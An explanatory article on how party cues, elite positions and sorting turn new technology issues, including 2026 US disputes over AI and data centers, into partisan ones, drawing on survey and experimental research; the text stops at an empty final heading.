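# How New Technology Issues Become Partisan: Elite Cues, Party Sorting and the Case of AI Risk

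## What party cues, sorting and issue ownership are

Some new technologies divide American voters by party within months of reaching the news, while others never do. To explain the difference, political scientists consider the technology itself, but they focus more on what politicians, donors and commentators say about it. Most voters have no opinion on a new technical issue when they first hear of it, and many adopt the position of a party they already support.

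The parties have grown further apart on one AI question while agreeing on another. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported in July that attitudes toward data centers, the large computing facilities that run AI systems, had become more negative and more politically divided in six months. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In that survey, in September, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Part of the contrast may be that data centers raise questions about pollution and energy, which had long divided the parties, while human control of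 machines has no such history.

### Why most people have no settled view

The classic evidence comes from the political scientist Philip Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), which used a study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse estimated from voting records that the figure for members of Congress would be about 90%.

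Across three interviews, people's first answers predicted their third as well as their second answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second answers should have been the better predictor, because less time had passed. Converse could find only one plausible explanation: some people had fixed opinions, and the rest answered more or less at random. If a share *p* of the public has a fixed opinion and everyone else tosses a coin, the share who pick the same side twice is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. If that share is thirteen in twenty, *p* = 0.3, so three people in ten have a fixed opinion.

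That figure is only a rough guide, because the model fitted just one question almost perfectly. That question asked whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse put fewer than a fifth of the electorate in its "issue public", the people to whom a controversy is real enough that they have an opinion about it. The model fitted the other questions somewhat less well, and for those Converse allowed for a small third group who had truly changed their minds.

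Converse checked whether bad questions explained the unstable answers by picking out people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that subject were much steadier, so bad questions alone don't explain the instability. Later researchers have argued that vague wording explains more of it than Converse allowed, and the interviews date from the 1950s and 1960. But the argument that many people lack settled opinions is easier to make for a new technology, since few people have had any reason to think about it.

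In those interviews, people's loyalty to a party was far more stable than their opinion on any issue. Converse found this ironic, because in theory a party is only a means to the policies its voters want. If a voter likes both a party and a policy, and then learns that the party has turned against the policy, either the loyalty or the opinion has to give way. On Converse's evidence, the opinion is weaker for most people.

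Converse also argued that a few people work out which positions belong together, and the public receives the results in "packages". People can easily learn that two ideas go together without learning why. The contents of a package depend a good deal on history, so it is hard to guess which party will end up opposing a new machine just from knowing what it does. By 1964 the temperance movement, which campaigned against alcohol, seemed to belong to the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left. The Shakers, a strict and unworldly religious sect, prized machinery and built an early washing machine, which surprised visitors who expected them to shun machines as the Amish do.

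### The basic terms

In this field, an *elite* is anyone whose public position reaches many voters, such as an officeholder, party leader, donor, executive or commentator. A *party cue* is information about which party or party leader supports or opposes a position. When Donald Trump endorses a bill, Republican voters receive an *in-party cue*, a signal from their own side, while Democrats receive an *out-party cue*, which may make them less likely to support the bill.

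Concern about the federal budget deficit, for example, has shifted between the parties, according to a London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2019). Under George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call reducing the deficit a top priority. Republicans overtook them once Barack Obama took office, and under Trump the concern began to shift back toward Democrats. The blog's explanation is that voters take cues from leaders, who warn about overspending when their party is out of power. That probably explains most of the pattern, though voters could also produce it without cues, by disliking what the other party borrows money for.

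The *partisan gap* is the percentage of Democrats holding a view minus the percentage of Republicans holding it. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. Despite this gap, a majority of each party gave the same answer. Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California found the same pattern in October 2026, when 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI (*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026).

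*Salience* is how much attention voters give an issue and how much it affects their choices. Agreement in a poll is a poor measure of salience. A month after Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's survey, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In *Democrats Win Senate Control in a Major Blow to Trump*, Elliott (2026) attributed their success in the close Senate races to the national mood about Trump, the economy and the war with Iran, and did not list AI among the causes.

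*Party sorting* means that people's opinions increasingly match their party. It can happen while the overall spread of opinion stays the same, for instance when voters keep their views and change parties. *Polarization* means that opinions move toward the extremes. Journalists often use "polarized" for both, so a headline about a polarized public may describe only a wider gap between the parties.

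*Issue ownership* means that voters associate an issue with one party or believe that party handles it better. Americans have tended to connect crime and taxes with Republicans, and health care and education with Democrats. A party gains when a campaign turns to an issue it owns, so each party has a reason to talk about its own issues and steer attention away from its opponent's.

How parties compete also depends on the kind of issue. On a *valence issue*, nearly everyone shares the goal and the parties compete over competence. Corruption is the standard example because no candidate runs in favor of it, so each side claims to be the one that will clean it up. On a *position issue*, such as abortion, people want different outcomes and the parties take opposing sides. An issue can change from one kind to the other. For example, almost anyone can endorse keeping AI under human control as a general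 goal, but people who share that goal may well disagree about whether pausing the development of advanced systems is worth the drawbacks.

### How an issue acquires a party

Put together, these ideas describe a chain of events by which an unfamiliar issue becomes partisan:

1. Elites commit. Leaders of the two parties take public positions, and the positions differ.
2. News outlets and commentators report who stands where.
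3. Voters adopt the position of the party they already support.
4. Party and opinion align, so that a voter's party becomes a good guide to the voter's view.
5. One party becomes identified with the issue, as its cause or its strength.

Each link can fail. Leaders may stay silent, split among themselves, or all take the same side, leaving voters with no contrast to follow. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment in which human participants moved toward their own party's stance only when the researchers presented the parties as polarized on the issue.

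Voters can also follow only the positions they have heard of, and they may hear more than a party label. The same paper summarizes an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman (2015) on fracking, which extracts oil and gas by fracturing rock, and carbon nanotubes, which are microscopic cylinders of carbon. Scientific information could raise support for these technologies, while politicized information could lower it. Warnings and corrections raised support among people exposed to the politicized information, so its effect was at least partly reversible in the short run.

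Some voters hear their party's position and do not adopt it. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) point out that the influence of party cues varies greatly from one context to another. Their two large-scale experiments identify one reason, which is that information about the policy itself weakened the cue's influence. Effortful thinking on its own did not, which suggests that voters need information to reason with.

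Data centers may be a case of voters not following a party leader's cue. Trump has pushed for more AI infrastructure, but CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) show that only 29% of supporters of his MAGA movement would back a data center within ten miles of home, while 40% would oppose one. Of the same group, nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulation, and 27% preferred a pause. MAGA supporters were still much less opposed to a nearby data center than the whole electorate (63%) or Democrats (80%). Trump may have softened their opposition, or they may have minded less anyway, and one poll cannot show which.

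The last two links can fail as well. Opinion may differ somewhat by party while majorities of both parties remain on the same side, as on AI regulation in October 2026. Voters who have divided by party may still trust neither party with the issue. Influence also does not always run from elites to voters. Some opinions do not change in response to leaders at all, and politicians sometimes follow voters who have already moved.

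### American AI politics in outline

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) describes how Trump, a Republican, has treated the growth of the AI industry as a national priority. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted faster infrastructure permits and fewer regulatory obstacles. In September 2026, the White House and leading AI executives agreed to a safety accord that emphasized company-run safeguards, external audits and oversight by company boards. The accord relied on the companies' own commitments and created no regulator. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, had started the discussions and circulated language for it. Political donations included $25 million that Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, personally gave to a pro-Trump fundraising group in 2025.

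The administration's friendly relationship with AI companies has limits. The Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic over restrictions involving autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in September 2026 a federal appeals panel upheld the government's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The administration has therefore given voters mixed cues about AI companies.

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 midterm elections, as Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. According to Elliott, no president had faced a Congress controlled entirely by the other party since Obama's last two years. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy (2026) expects closer oversight of the tech industry after the new majorities take over in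 2027, since the majority party runs the committees that can summon witnesses and demand documents. Passing laws will be harder because Trump can still veto them, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. The winners also did not campaign on a common AI program, and Franzen sees "no single Democratic AI mandate" in results that came from very different states and candidates.

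"AI" in any case covers several disputes, and they need not divide the same way.

The dispute over data centers concerns electricity prices, water, land and pollution, and how it divides voters can depend on which of these a pollster asks about. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report on an AP-NORC survey from July 2026. About two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, a larger share than about half a year earlier, compared with about four in ten Republicans. But most Democrats and most Republicans favored limiting the number of new data centers. Republicans who aren't concerned about carbon emissions may still object to higher electricity bills.

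The dispute over jobs is about who loses work to AI and what the government owes them. In the September AP-NORC survey, similar shares of both parties said protecting American workers should be a high priority, though they might disagree if they had to choose between, for example, retraining programs and a tax on automation. Arguments about children concern what chatbots may say to minors and how much AI belongs in schools. They draw on worries about family and safety, which neither party would willingly let the other claim as its own issues.

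*Preemption* is a federal rule that stops US states from enforcing their own AI laws. Companies that dislike following different rules in different states have reason to want it. It also creates conflict between the federal government and the states, and a governor of either party may resent losing the power to legislate.

Finally, *AI risk* means severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. The surveys' closest measure of partisanship on AI risk is the question about human control, which Democrats and Republicans answered similarly. It is an imperfect measure because the pollsters asked about human control as a priority for government and did not ask how likely a catastrophe is or what anyone should give up to prevent it.

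## How a voter takes a position from a party leader

*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, is the most influential account of how people pick up opinions from leaders. Zaller starts from the kind of person Converse interviewed, who has a loose store of reasons for and against things, which Zaller calls *considerations*, but no settled view. When a pollster asks a question, this person makes up an answer from whichever considerations come to mind. Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model describes how people acquire considerations and later draw on them.

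### Zaller's model

A student handout, Masaryk University's *John Zaller's RAS Model*, reproduces the model's four axioms:

- **Reception.** The more a person engages with an issue, the more likely that person is to come across political messages about it and understand them.
- **Resistance.** People tend to resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash.
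- **Accessibility.** Considerations that someone has thought about recently come to mind fastest.
- **Response.** People answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.

Voters find it especially hard to resist an argument on a technical issue. An argument for inspecting computing centers doesn't sound Democratic or Republican, so voters can reject it on party grounds only after a party cue shows them who is making it.

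For a single message, the chance that a voter's opinion changes is the chance of receiving the message times the chance of accepting it once received:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given receipt)

The more attention voters pay to politics, the more likely they are to hear a message from the other party and the less likely they are to accept it. Inattentive voters seldom hear the message, while very attentive voters recognize it as the other side's. Voters in between hear a fair amount and often don't know enough to object, so they can be the easiest for the other party to persuade.

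Voters usually hear more than one side. In *Information, Values, and Opinion*, Zaller (1991) extended the two-step calculation to two opposing messages, either or both of which may affect a voter. In *A Formal Theory of Public Opinion*, Diermeier and Schnabel (2025) built a mathematical theory on Zaller's 1992 book.

Sampling could explain unstable answers like those Converse found. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, start from surveys in which only 45 to 55 percent of people gave the same answer six months apart. Sampling also means that a leader can move opinion without converting anyone. In another chapter of his 1992 book, *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, Zaller treats a change of opinion as a change in the balance of considerations. Suppose someone has three reasons to favor a policy and two to oppose it, and a speech adds two more against.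 That person will now oppose the policy more often than before, while still accepting all three reasons in its favor.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Congress is debating a proposal to license the makers of a new machine. A voter who pays little attention to politics has a 20% chance of receiving a given message about the proposal, a voter who pays moderate attention has a 50% chance, and a very attentive voter has an 80% chance. All three accept 80% of the messages they receive from their own party's leaders. The least attentive voter rarely notices whose message it is, and so accepts 70% of the messages received from the other party's leaders. The moderately attentive voter accepts 40% of them, and the very attentive voter accepts 10%.

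A voter who has accepted only the favorable message supports licensing, and one who has accepted only the unfavorable message opposes it. A voter who has accepted both or neither is equally likely to support or oppose it. If *p* is the chance of accepting the favorable message and *q* the chance of accepting the unfavorable one, the chance of supporting licensing is ½(1 + *p* − *q*).

When the leaders of both parties favor licensing, voters receive no unfavorable message, so *q* is zero. When Democratic leaders favor it and Republican leaders oppose it, each voter may receive both messages. For a very attentive Democrat, *p* = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and *q* = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which gives a 78% chance of support.

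| Attention to politics | Support in both parties when leaders agree | Democrats' support when leaders split | Republicans' support when leaders split | Partisan gap when leaders split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 58% | 51% | 49% | 2 points |
| Middle | 70% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| High | 82% | 78% | 22% | 56 points |

Attentive voters divide most along party lines, partly because they hear more messages but mainly because they know who sent them. If inattentive voters heard messages as often as attentive voters but still could not tell the sources apart, their partisan gap would grow only from 2 points to 8.

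A poll of the whole public can hide much of this division. If 50% of voters pay little attention to politics, 30% pay moderate attention and 20% pay close attention, the overall gap is about 18 points, even though the gap among those paying close attention is already 56 points.

### How well the model fits

Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to the American Political Process* apply the model to support for war. In the "mainstream" pattern, elites agree, and better-informed citizens support the war more. In the "polarization" pattern, elites split, and better-informed citizens follow the leaders who share their politics.

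Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, gives an example of elites agreeing. In late summer 1971 President Nixon, a Republican, announced wage and price controls, a major departure from his administration's policy. Commentators across the political spectrum praised the decision. Researchers at Columbia University were already surveying political activists and found that support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% virtually overnight. Democratic activists already tended to favor controls and changed little. In Gallup polls, support among the general public rose about 10 points over the following weeks.

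Activists pay more attention to politics than most people, so the difference between 45 points and 10 fits the model. But that difference probably overstates the effect of attention, because the public included many Democrats, whose opinions may have had less room to change.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) uses a 2008 survey of registered voters to study opinion when elites disagree. On issues including the Iraq war, global warming, abortion and health insurance, Democrats and Republicans differed most among the best informed. In the best-informed quarter, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no restrictions on abortion, compared with 27% of everyone else. Zaller doubts that logic connects the two opinions and suspects that people took both from the same leaders. But he accepts that a single survey cannot rule out the possibility that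 informed people reason from their own values and reach similar conclusions.

A Canadian test supported only half of the model. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, studied the 1988 election, in which the Conservatives supported a free trade agreement with the United States and the other two main parties opposed it. As expected at the reception step, the most aware voters were more likely to know where the parties stood on ties with the United States (65% of the most aware third knew, against 30% of the least aware third). But among people who knew the parties' positions, the more aware were no more likely to bring their opinion on the agreement into line with their party and general outlook.

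Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a fierce campaign, anyone who receives the messages can connect them to their own values. Their test may also have been hard for the model to pass, because attention matters at the acceptance step by teaching people who stands where, and the test included only people who already knew. If so, a voter may not need a general interest in politics to follow a party on a new technology. Hearing one well-publicized fact, which side the party's leaders have taken, may be enough.

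Zaller came to think he had overstated the importance of opinions formed this way. He cites the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that people adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but then give those positions little weight when they vote. Zaller also points out that politicians often choose positions by guessing what the public will want.

### Shortcut or loyalty

Zaller's model is mostly about who follows a leader, and political scientists disagree about why people follow. Some think a party cue is a reasonable shortcut. Studying a bill takes hours and one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who usually agrees with a party can sensibly assume that its leaders have judged the bill much as the voter would have. Others think that voters, out of loyalty, want to side with their party and then look for arguments that justify doing so. Researchers call this partisan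 motivated reasoning.

The two explanations differ most clearly when a voter also knows what the policy contains. If voters use cues as shortcuts, they should rely on that knowledge instead, since someone who has read that a bill cuts benefits has less need to guess this from its sponsors. If voters follow cues out of loyalty, the cues should keep their influence, and voters should reinterpret the content to fit them. Voters who use a shortcut should also read less carefully after seeing the party label, while loyal partisans may read just as carefully to find justifications.

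In *Party Over Policy*, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) compared the influence of party labels with that of policy content. He gave strongly partisan college students an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. In the generous version, a family with one child received almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. In the stringent version, the family received $250 a month and partial insurance, with a lifetime limit of eighteen months. Each plan was more extreme than any real program at the time. According to the report, either 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. The report also quoted politicians from both parties. The students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

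| Plan in Cohen's first study | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberal students preferred a harsh plan from Democrats to a lavish one from Republicans, and conservative students liked a lavish plan from Republicans best. A plan's content still had some effect, though not the one ideology would suggest, since both groups rated a plan higher when it went against its backers' reputation. They may have trusted politicians more for departing from their usual line.

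Without labels, the students preferred the plan that fit their ideology. In a second study, liberals who saw no party labels rated the generous plan 4.75 and the stringent plan 3.31. Liberals who were told that Democrats backed the stringent plan rated it 5.00, and those who were told that Republicans backed the generous plan rated it 3.20. Liberals who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed the label as much as the rest. In a third study, conservatives read both plans side by side, and party labels reversed their preference too.

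The third study also tested whether the labels made people read less carefully. Students with and without labels reported reading the plans with equal care, and both groups recalled about ten details. This counts against a simple version of the shortcut explanation, although the students expected a memory test, which gave them an unusual reason to pay attention.

In a fourth study, liberal students read about a job training program for people on welfare and wrote editorials that they believed would reach policymakers. Of those told nothing about either party's position, 76% wrote in favor. Of those told that Democrats opposed the program, 71% wrote against it. Knowing the party's position seems to have changed what students thought the program was. Among those told of the Democrats' opposition, 54% mainly described a stringent program, for example one that pushed people into menial labor,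 compared with 16% of the others. Students also thought party lawmakers had influenced them less than other people, rating that influence at 3.43 out of 7 for themselves, 5.24 for the average Democrat at their school and 5.61 for the average Republican.

Loyalty could explain these results, but some of them could also arise because voters use a party's position as a shortcut for judging a policy. A liberal who hears that Democrats oppose a job training program may reasonably suspect a catch, such as menial labor. Another detail of the fourth study is harder to explain this way. Students who read clear evidence that the program worked rated the arguments as equally strong whether or not they knew that Democrats opposed it, yet knowing this lowered their support for the program as much as it did for other students.

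Cohen's main studies were small, with 28 to 79 students each, and he chose people with strong party ties. He also accepted that a harsh enough plan could have broken the pattern, since liberals might well refuse to follow Democrats who wanted to end all government aid. Nemčok and colleagues (2025, *Public Opinion Quarterly*) offer some evidence of similar behavior outside the laboratory, from a natural quasi-experiment, in which real events take the place of random assignment. They argue that voters can adopt positions that clash with their own ideology, which leaves them with less reason to punish a party for cutting welfare.

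Later experiments give each explanation some support. The shortcut explanation predicts Tappin and Mckay's finding that policy information weakens party cues. But Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, found that asking people to form an accurate opinion of an energy law reduced the influence of party, which suggests that accuracy had not been their only aim. Most voters are probably capable of both kinds of cue-taking. For a new technology, where few people know what a bill would do, the two will often lead to the same position.

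### Cues from the opposing party

Cohen always told students both parties' positions together. A liberal who rejected a Republican plan might have been following Democrats or reacting against Republicans, and Cohen acknowledged that his design could not separate the two.

During the 2008 presidential campaign, Barack Obama and John McCain took the same position on certain questions of immigration reform and housing foreclosures, so the political scientist Stephen Nicholson could truthfully attach either man's name to the same policy. He randomly assigned people to read a description of the policy that named no supporter, named Obama as a supporter, or named McCain as one. He published the results in 2012 and summarized them in *Polarizing Cues* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014).

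Democrats were more likely to oppose a policy when they learned that McCain supported it, and Republicans reacted the same way to Obama. Neither man's support made voters in his own party more favorable to the policy. Nicholson found the same pattern with President Bush, whose endorsement put off Democrats without persuading Republicans. Party labels did not have this effect, so voters seem to have been reacting to particular politicians.

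In the licensing example above, a Republican who rejects the Democrats' message keeps the opinion he already had. Nicholson's subjects went further and moved away from the policy, as if the endorsement itself were a reason to oppose it.

People may not have followed their own candidate because many already knew or assumed where he stood, since the experiments took place during a presidential campaign. They may also have already liked the policy about as much as they were going to. Nixon's announcement was different on both counts, because it reversed a position that Republican activists had known and largely shared. The opposing leader's endorsement is therefore likely to matter more when voters strongly dislike that leader and have nothing new to learn from their own. Their own leader's endorsement can matter more when it surprises them.

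Nicholson's result also means that voters can divide after only one party has spoken. A president who endorses a policy on a new technology may create a partisan gap without persuading anyone in his own party, if his endorsement turns voters in the other party against the policy.

### When the parties seem far apart

The strength of a cue also depends on how divided the parties appear to be. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, tested this on offshore oil and gas drilling and on the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had come to the United States illegally as children. Republicans tended to favor drilling and oppose the bill, while Democrats tended to take the opposite positions.

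Participants read arguments for and against the policy. The researchers had tested the arguments on other people to find strong and weak ones, and they varied the pairings so that supporters had the better case, opponents did, or the two sides were evenly matched. Some participants read only the arguments. Others also learned which party was on which side, in one of two versions. The mild version described the parties as not very far apart, with members of each on both sides. The polarized version described them as far apart, with each party's members on the same side.

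Participants who read no party labels sided with the stronger argument. Those who read the mild labels also tended to do so, even when their own party was on the other side. Those who read the polarized labels sided with their party even when it had the weaker argument. For example, Democrats in this group who read a strong case for drilling and a weak case against it became less favorable to drilling. The polarized labels also made people more confident in their opinions, although they had relied less on the arguments.

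Each party took the same side in both versions, which differed only in how far apart and how united the parties appeared. Using the party as a shortcut could explain part of the result, since a united party is a better guide to what its supporters would want than a divided one. But participants who read the polarized version also had a strong argument to consider, and it had swayed people who read the mild version. Their added confidence also suggests that they did not see the party label as a substitute for missing information.

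For a new technology, the finding means that evidence can change minds in both parties while each party still has prominent members on both sides of the issue. Once the parties line up against each other, the same evidence may have much less effect.

Voters' reactions to news about polarization also depend on whether it shows party leaders or the public as divided. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) examines stories that depict the public as polarized. Readers disliked seeing society as divided and moderated their own positions on the issues, but became more hostile to the other party.

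In the energy law experiment, Bolsen and colleagues found that party loyalty had less influence when some politicians from each party supported the law, but not when both parties supported it by consensus. One likely reason is that when both parties agree, voters can still follow their own party. When their party is split, they have no single position to copy and more reason to consider the law itself.

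## How large the effects of party cues are

The measured effects of party cues range from barely noticeable to almost half the length of an opinion scale. The largest come from small studies of committed partisans who knew little about the policy, and some of the smallest come from ordinary news articles.

In the online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate*, John Bullock (2011) expressed many of these results as percentages of each study's scale to make them easier to compare. On a five-point scale, for example, a shift of one point counts as 25%, because the ends of the scale are four points apart. In these units, Cohen's students moved by 25% to 43% when the parties swapped positions on welfare, and by 15% to 21% when the plan changed from generous to stringent.

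### Party labels against policy content

In Bullock's own experiments, by contrast, the content of a policy affected opinion more than the parties' positions did. In one experiment, 2,473 American adults read a newspaper article about a state bill on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The bill either extended coverage to nearly 100,000 people or reduced it for about as many. Some participants saw no party labels. Others read that 80 of 89 House Democrats had voted for the bill and 62 of 69 House Republicans against it, or that the parties had taken the opposite positions. Bullock then ran another version of the experiment with 3,713 adults. Changing the bill from an expansion to a cut moved opinion by 21% to 28% of the scale, while reversing the parties' positions moved it by 9% to 11%.

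Bullock gave participants much more information about the policy than Cohen did. Ten of the sixteen paragraphs in the article they read described what the bill would do, compared with one or two in Cohen's reports. Bullock's participants were also a broader group than Cohen's strongly partisan students. Both differences should reduce the effect of party labels in Bullock's experiments, and comparing the two studies can't show which mattered more.

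Whether party or policy has the larger effect can also change within a single study. In a 1992 experiment that Bullock includes in the comparison, Riggle and colleagues asked students to evaluate political candidates. When students read about one candidate, changing the candidate's voting record moved their approval by 23%, and changing the party moved it by only 3%. When they compared two rivals, party moved approval by 10% and the voting record by 1% or 2%. Choosing between two sides seems to make people think about party, and most political news presents such a choice.

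In a 2009 experiment, Adam Berinsky asked 4,019 American adults whether the United States should intervene militarily in South Korea. Support was 12% to 22% higher when both parties favored intervention than when both opposed it. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely number of casualties had a smaller effect, moving support by 5% to 12%. In Denmark, Slothuus and de Vreese (2010) found that party cues moved support for privatizing home care for older people by 13% and support for a trade agreement by 20%.

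### When a leader takes both sides

A Republican who agrees with a Republican president may be following the president, or both may hold the same conservative principles. Separating the two requires a leader who could believably take either side of an issue. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used Donald Trump in a 2019 study because his stated positions had changed so often. They told some people that Trump took the liberal side of an issue and others that he took the conservative side, and Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held.

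Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, repeated the test around the 2018 midterm elections with 978 people and 20 issues. One issue was raising the minimum wage to over $10 an hour. Some participants read only the proposal, while others also read either that Trump supported it or that he opposed it. The researchers scored a liberal answer as 1, a conservative answer as −1 and "don't know" as 0.

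According to the *Online Supplemental Materials* for Barber and Pope's study, hearing that Trump took the liberal side moved Republicans 0.24 points toward it, and hearing that he took the conservative side moved them 0.15 points the other way. The two groups therefore ended up 0.39 points apart on a scale 2 points long, or about 20% of its length. That is roughly twice the effect of reversing the parties in Bullock's experiments. Barber and Pope's participants read one sentence about each policy, so they had much less reason to disagree with Trump.

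Democrats hardly reacted to Trump's position in either direction. Their answers moved by 0.02 and 0.01, which is within the range of chance. This differs from Nicholson's finding that an opposing leader's endorsement drives voters away, possibly because many Democrats already had firm opinions on issues as familiar as abortion and gun control. Baum and Groeling (2009) found that students' approval of a president's handling of national security depended more on praise or criticism from their own party than from the other party. Cues from the opposing party drive voters away in some experiments, but this effect is less reliable than the pull of cues from their own party.

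| Study | Participants | Issue | Shift from party cues | Shift from policy content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 28 to 79 strongly partisan US students per study | State welfare plans | 25–43% | 15–21% |
| Berinsky | 4,019 US adults | Military intervention in South Korea | 12–22% | 5–12% |
| Bullock | 2,473 and 3,713 US adults | State health coverage | 9–11% | 21–28% |
| Slothuus and de Vreese | 925 Danish adults | Home care, trade agreement | 13–20% | Not comparable |
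| Barber and Pope | Republicans among 978 US adults | 20 national issues | About 20% | Not comparable |

The percentages come from different comparisons. Cohen and Bullock swapped the parties' positions, Berinsky moved both parties' positions together, and Barber and Pope changed only Trump's. Comparing "Trump supports this" with no cue will also produce a smaller percentage than comparing it with "Trump opposes this", even if voters behave identically in both studies.

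### Leaders and arguments together

A large cue effect could mean that voters stop listening to arguments once they know their leader's position. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this on 24 policy issues with 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some participants read a message and also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, held the opposite view.

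The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the messages did. But the messages moved people just as far when their leader disagreed as when they weren't told the leader's position. Participants seemed to add the two together as separate pieces of information. Suppose an argument for safety inspections raises a voter's support by 4 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 6. The voter ends up 2 points less supportive, so the argument appears to have failed, but support would have fallen by 6 points without it.

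This conflicts with Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus's finding that people who saw the parties as far apart followed their own party over the stronger argument. The later experiment covers many more issues, so it is the better guide to the average case. But it used the position of a single leader, while Druckman and colleagues described two parties opposing each other. Voters may weigh arguments normally when their leader disagrees, but give them less weight when the parties are fighting over the issue.

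### The price of an endorsement

Politico and the polling firm Public First measured the strength of a cue in dollars by showing 2,051 American adults pairs of hypothetical bills in October 2025 (Newsmax, 2025). The descriptions gave only measurable effects, such as changes in taxes, jobs or grocery costs, and whether Trump, Republican lawmakers or Democrats supported or opposed the bill. The typical Trump voter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump backed, but only $27 for one with Republican support that didn't mention Trump. The typical MAGA voter would also reject a tax cut if Trump and Republicans opposed it, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025).

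People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 would pay $61 a month for a bill that Democrats backed, nearly as much as Trump voters would pay for Trump's bill. Harris voters wanted a tax cut of $33 a month before they would support a bill that Trump approved of, so by this measure the out-party cue was about half as strong as the in-party one. Newsmax used the $33 figure to argue that Republicans are almost twice as willing as Democrats to pay for their side's policies, which its own figures don't support.

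These amounts are probably close to the most an endorsement can be worth. Public First deliberately left out what the bills were for, to keep support for a policy separate from support for a politician, so voters had little to judge by except the names. A Trump voter could reasonably guess that a bill Trump backed would do something worth $65 a month. Respondents also did not have to pay the amounts they accepted.

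### Outside the survey

In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), David Broockman and Daniel Butler report a field experiment in which American state legislators mailed official letters to their constituents. Randomly selected voters received a letter stating their legislator's position on an issue, with either extensive arguments or hardly any, also assigned at random. In a later survey that seemed unrelated to the letters, voters often took the legislator's position, even when the letter had offered little justification. They also did not think less of legislators who had taken positions the voters used to oppose.

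Those letters show that a real politician can change voters' opinions without giving much of an argument. But a letter addressed to a voter is an unusually direct cue, and the voter has probably heard little else about the legislator's view.

*How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) provides a broader test, based on five interviews with the same Danish voters around the time parties suddenly changed their positions on two major welfare policies. Voters' opinions changed immediately and substantially, in some cases against views they had held before. Because the researchers followed the same people, they could rule out that voters had simply moved to a party they already agreed with. They could not separate the effect of the party's new position from the effects of what accompanied it, such as the party's explanations and days of news coverage.

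*The effect of real-news party cues* (Skytte, 2025) measured something much narrower, how party references in real news articles change readers' opinions, and found much smaller effects. Skytte sampled 70 real articles about political proposals and prepared two versions of each, one with the references to the parties' positions and one without. In experiments with 12,177 Americans, the references had "mostly modest effects" on what readers thought of the proposals. Skytte points out that real articles tend to contain more policy information than the texts in most experiments, and that their party cues are more subtle and ambiguous.

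The Danish and American results are compatible because Skytte estimated the effect of adding a few phrases to one article, while Slothuus and Bisgaard observed the combined effect of a party publicly changing its position. A voter who follows the news during such a change may encounter the party's position dozens of times.

### Why experiments can mislead in both directions

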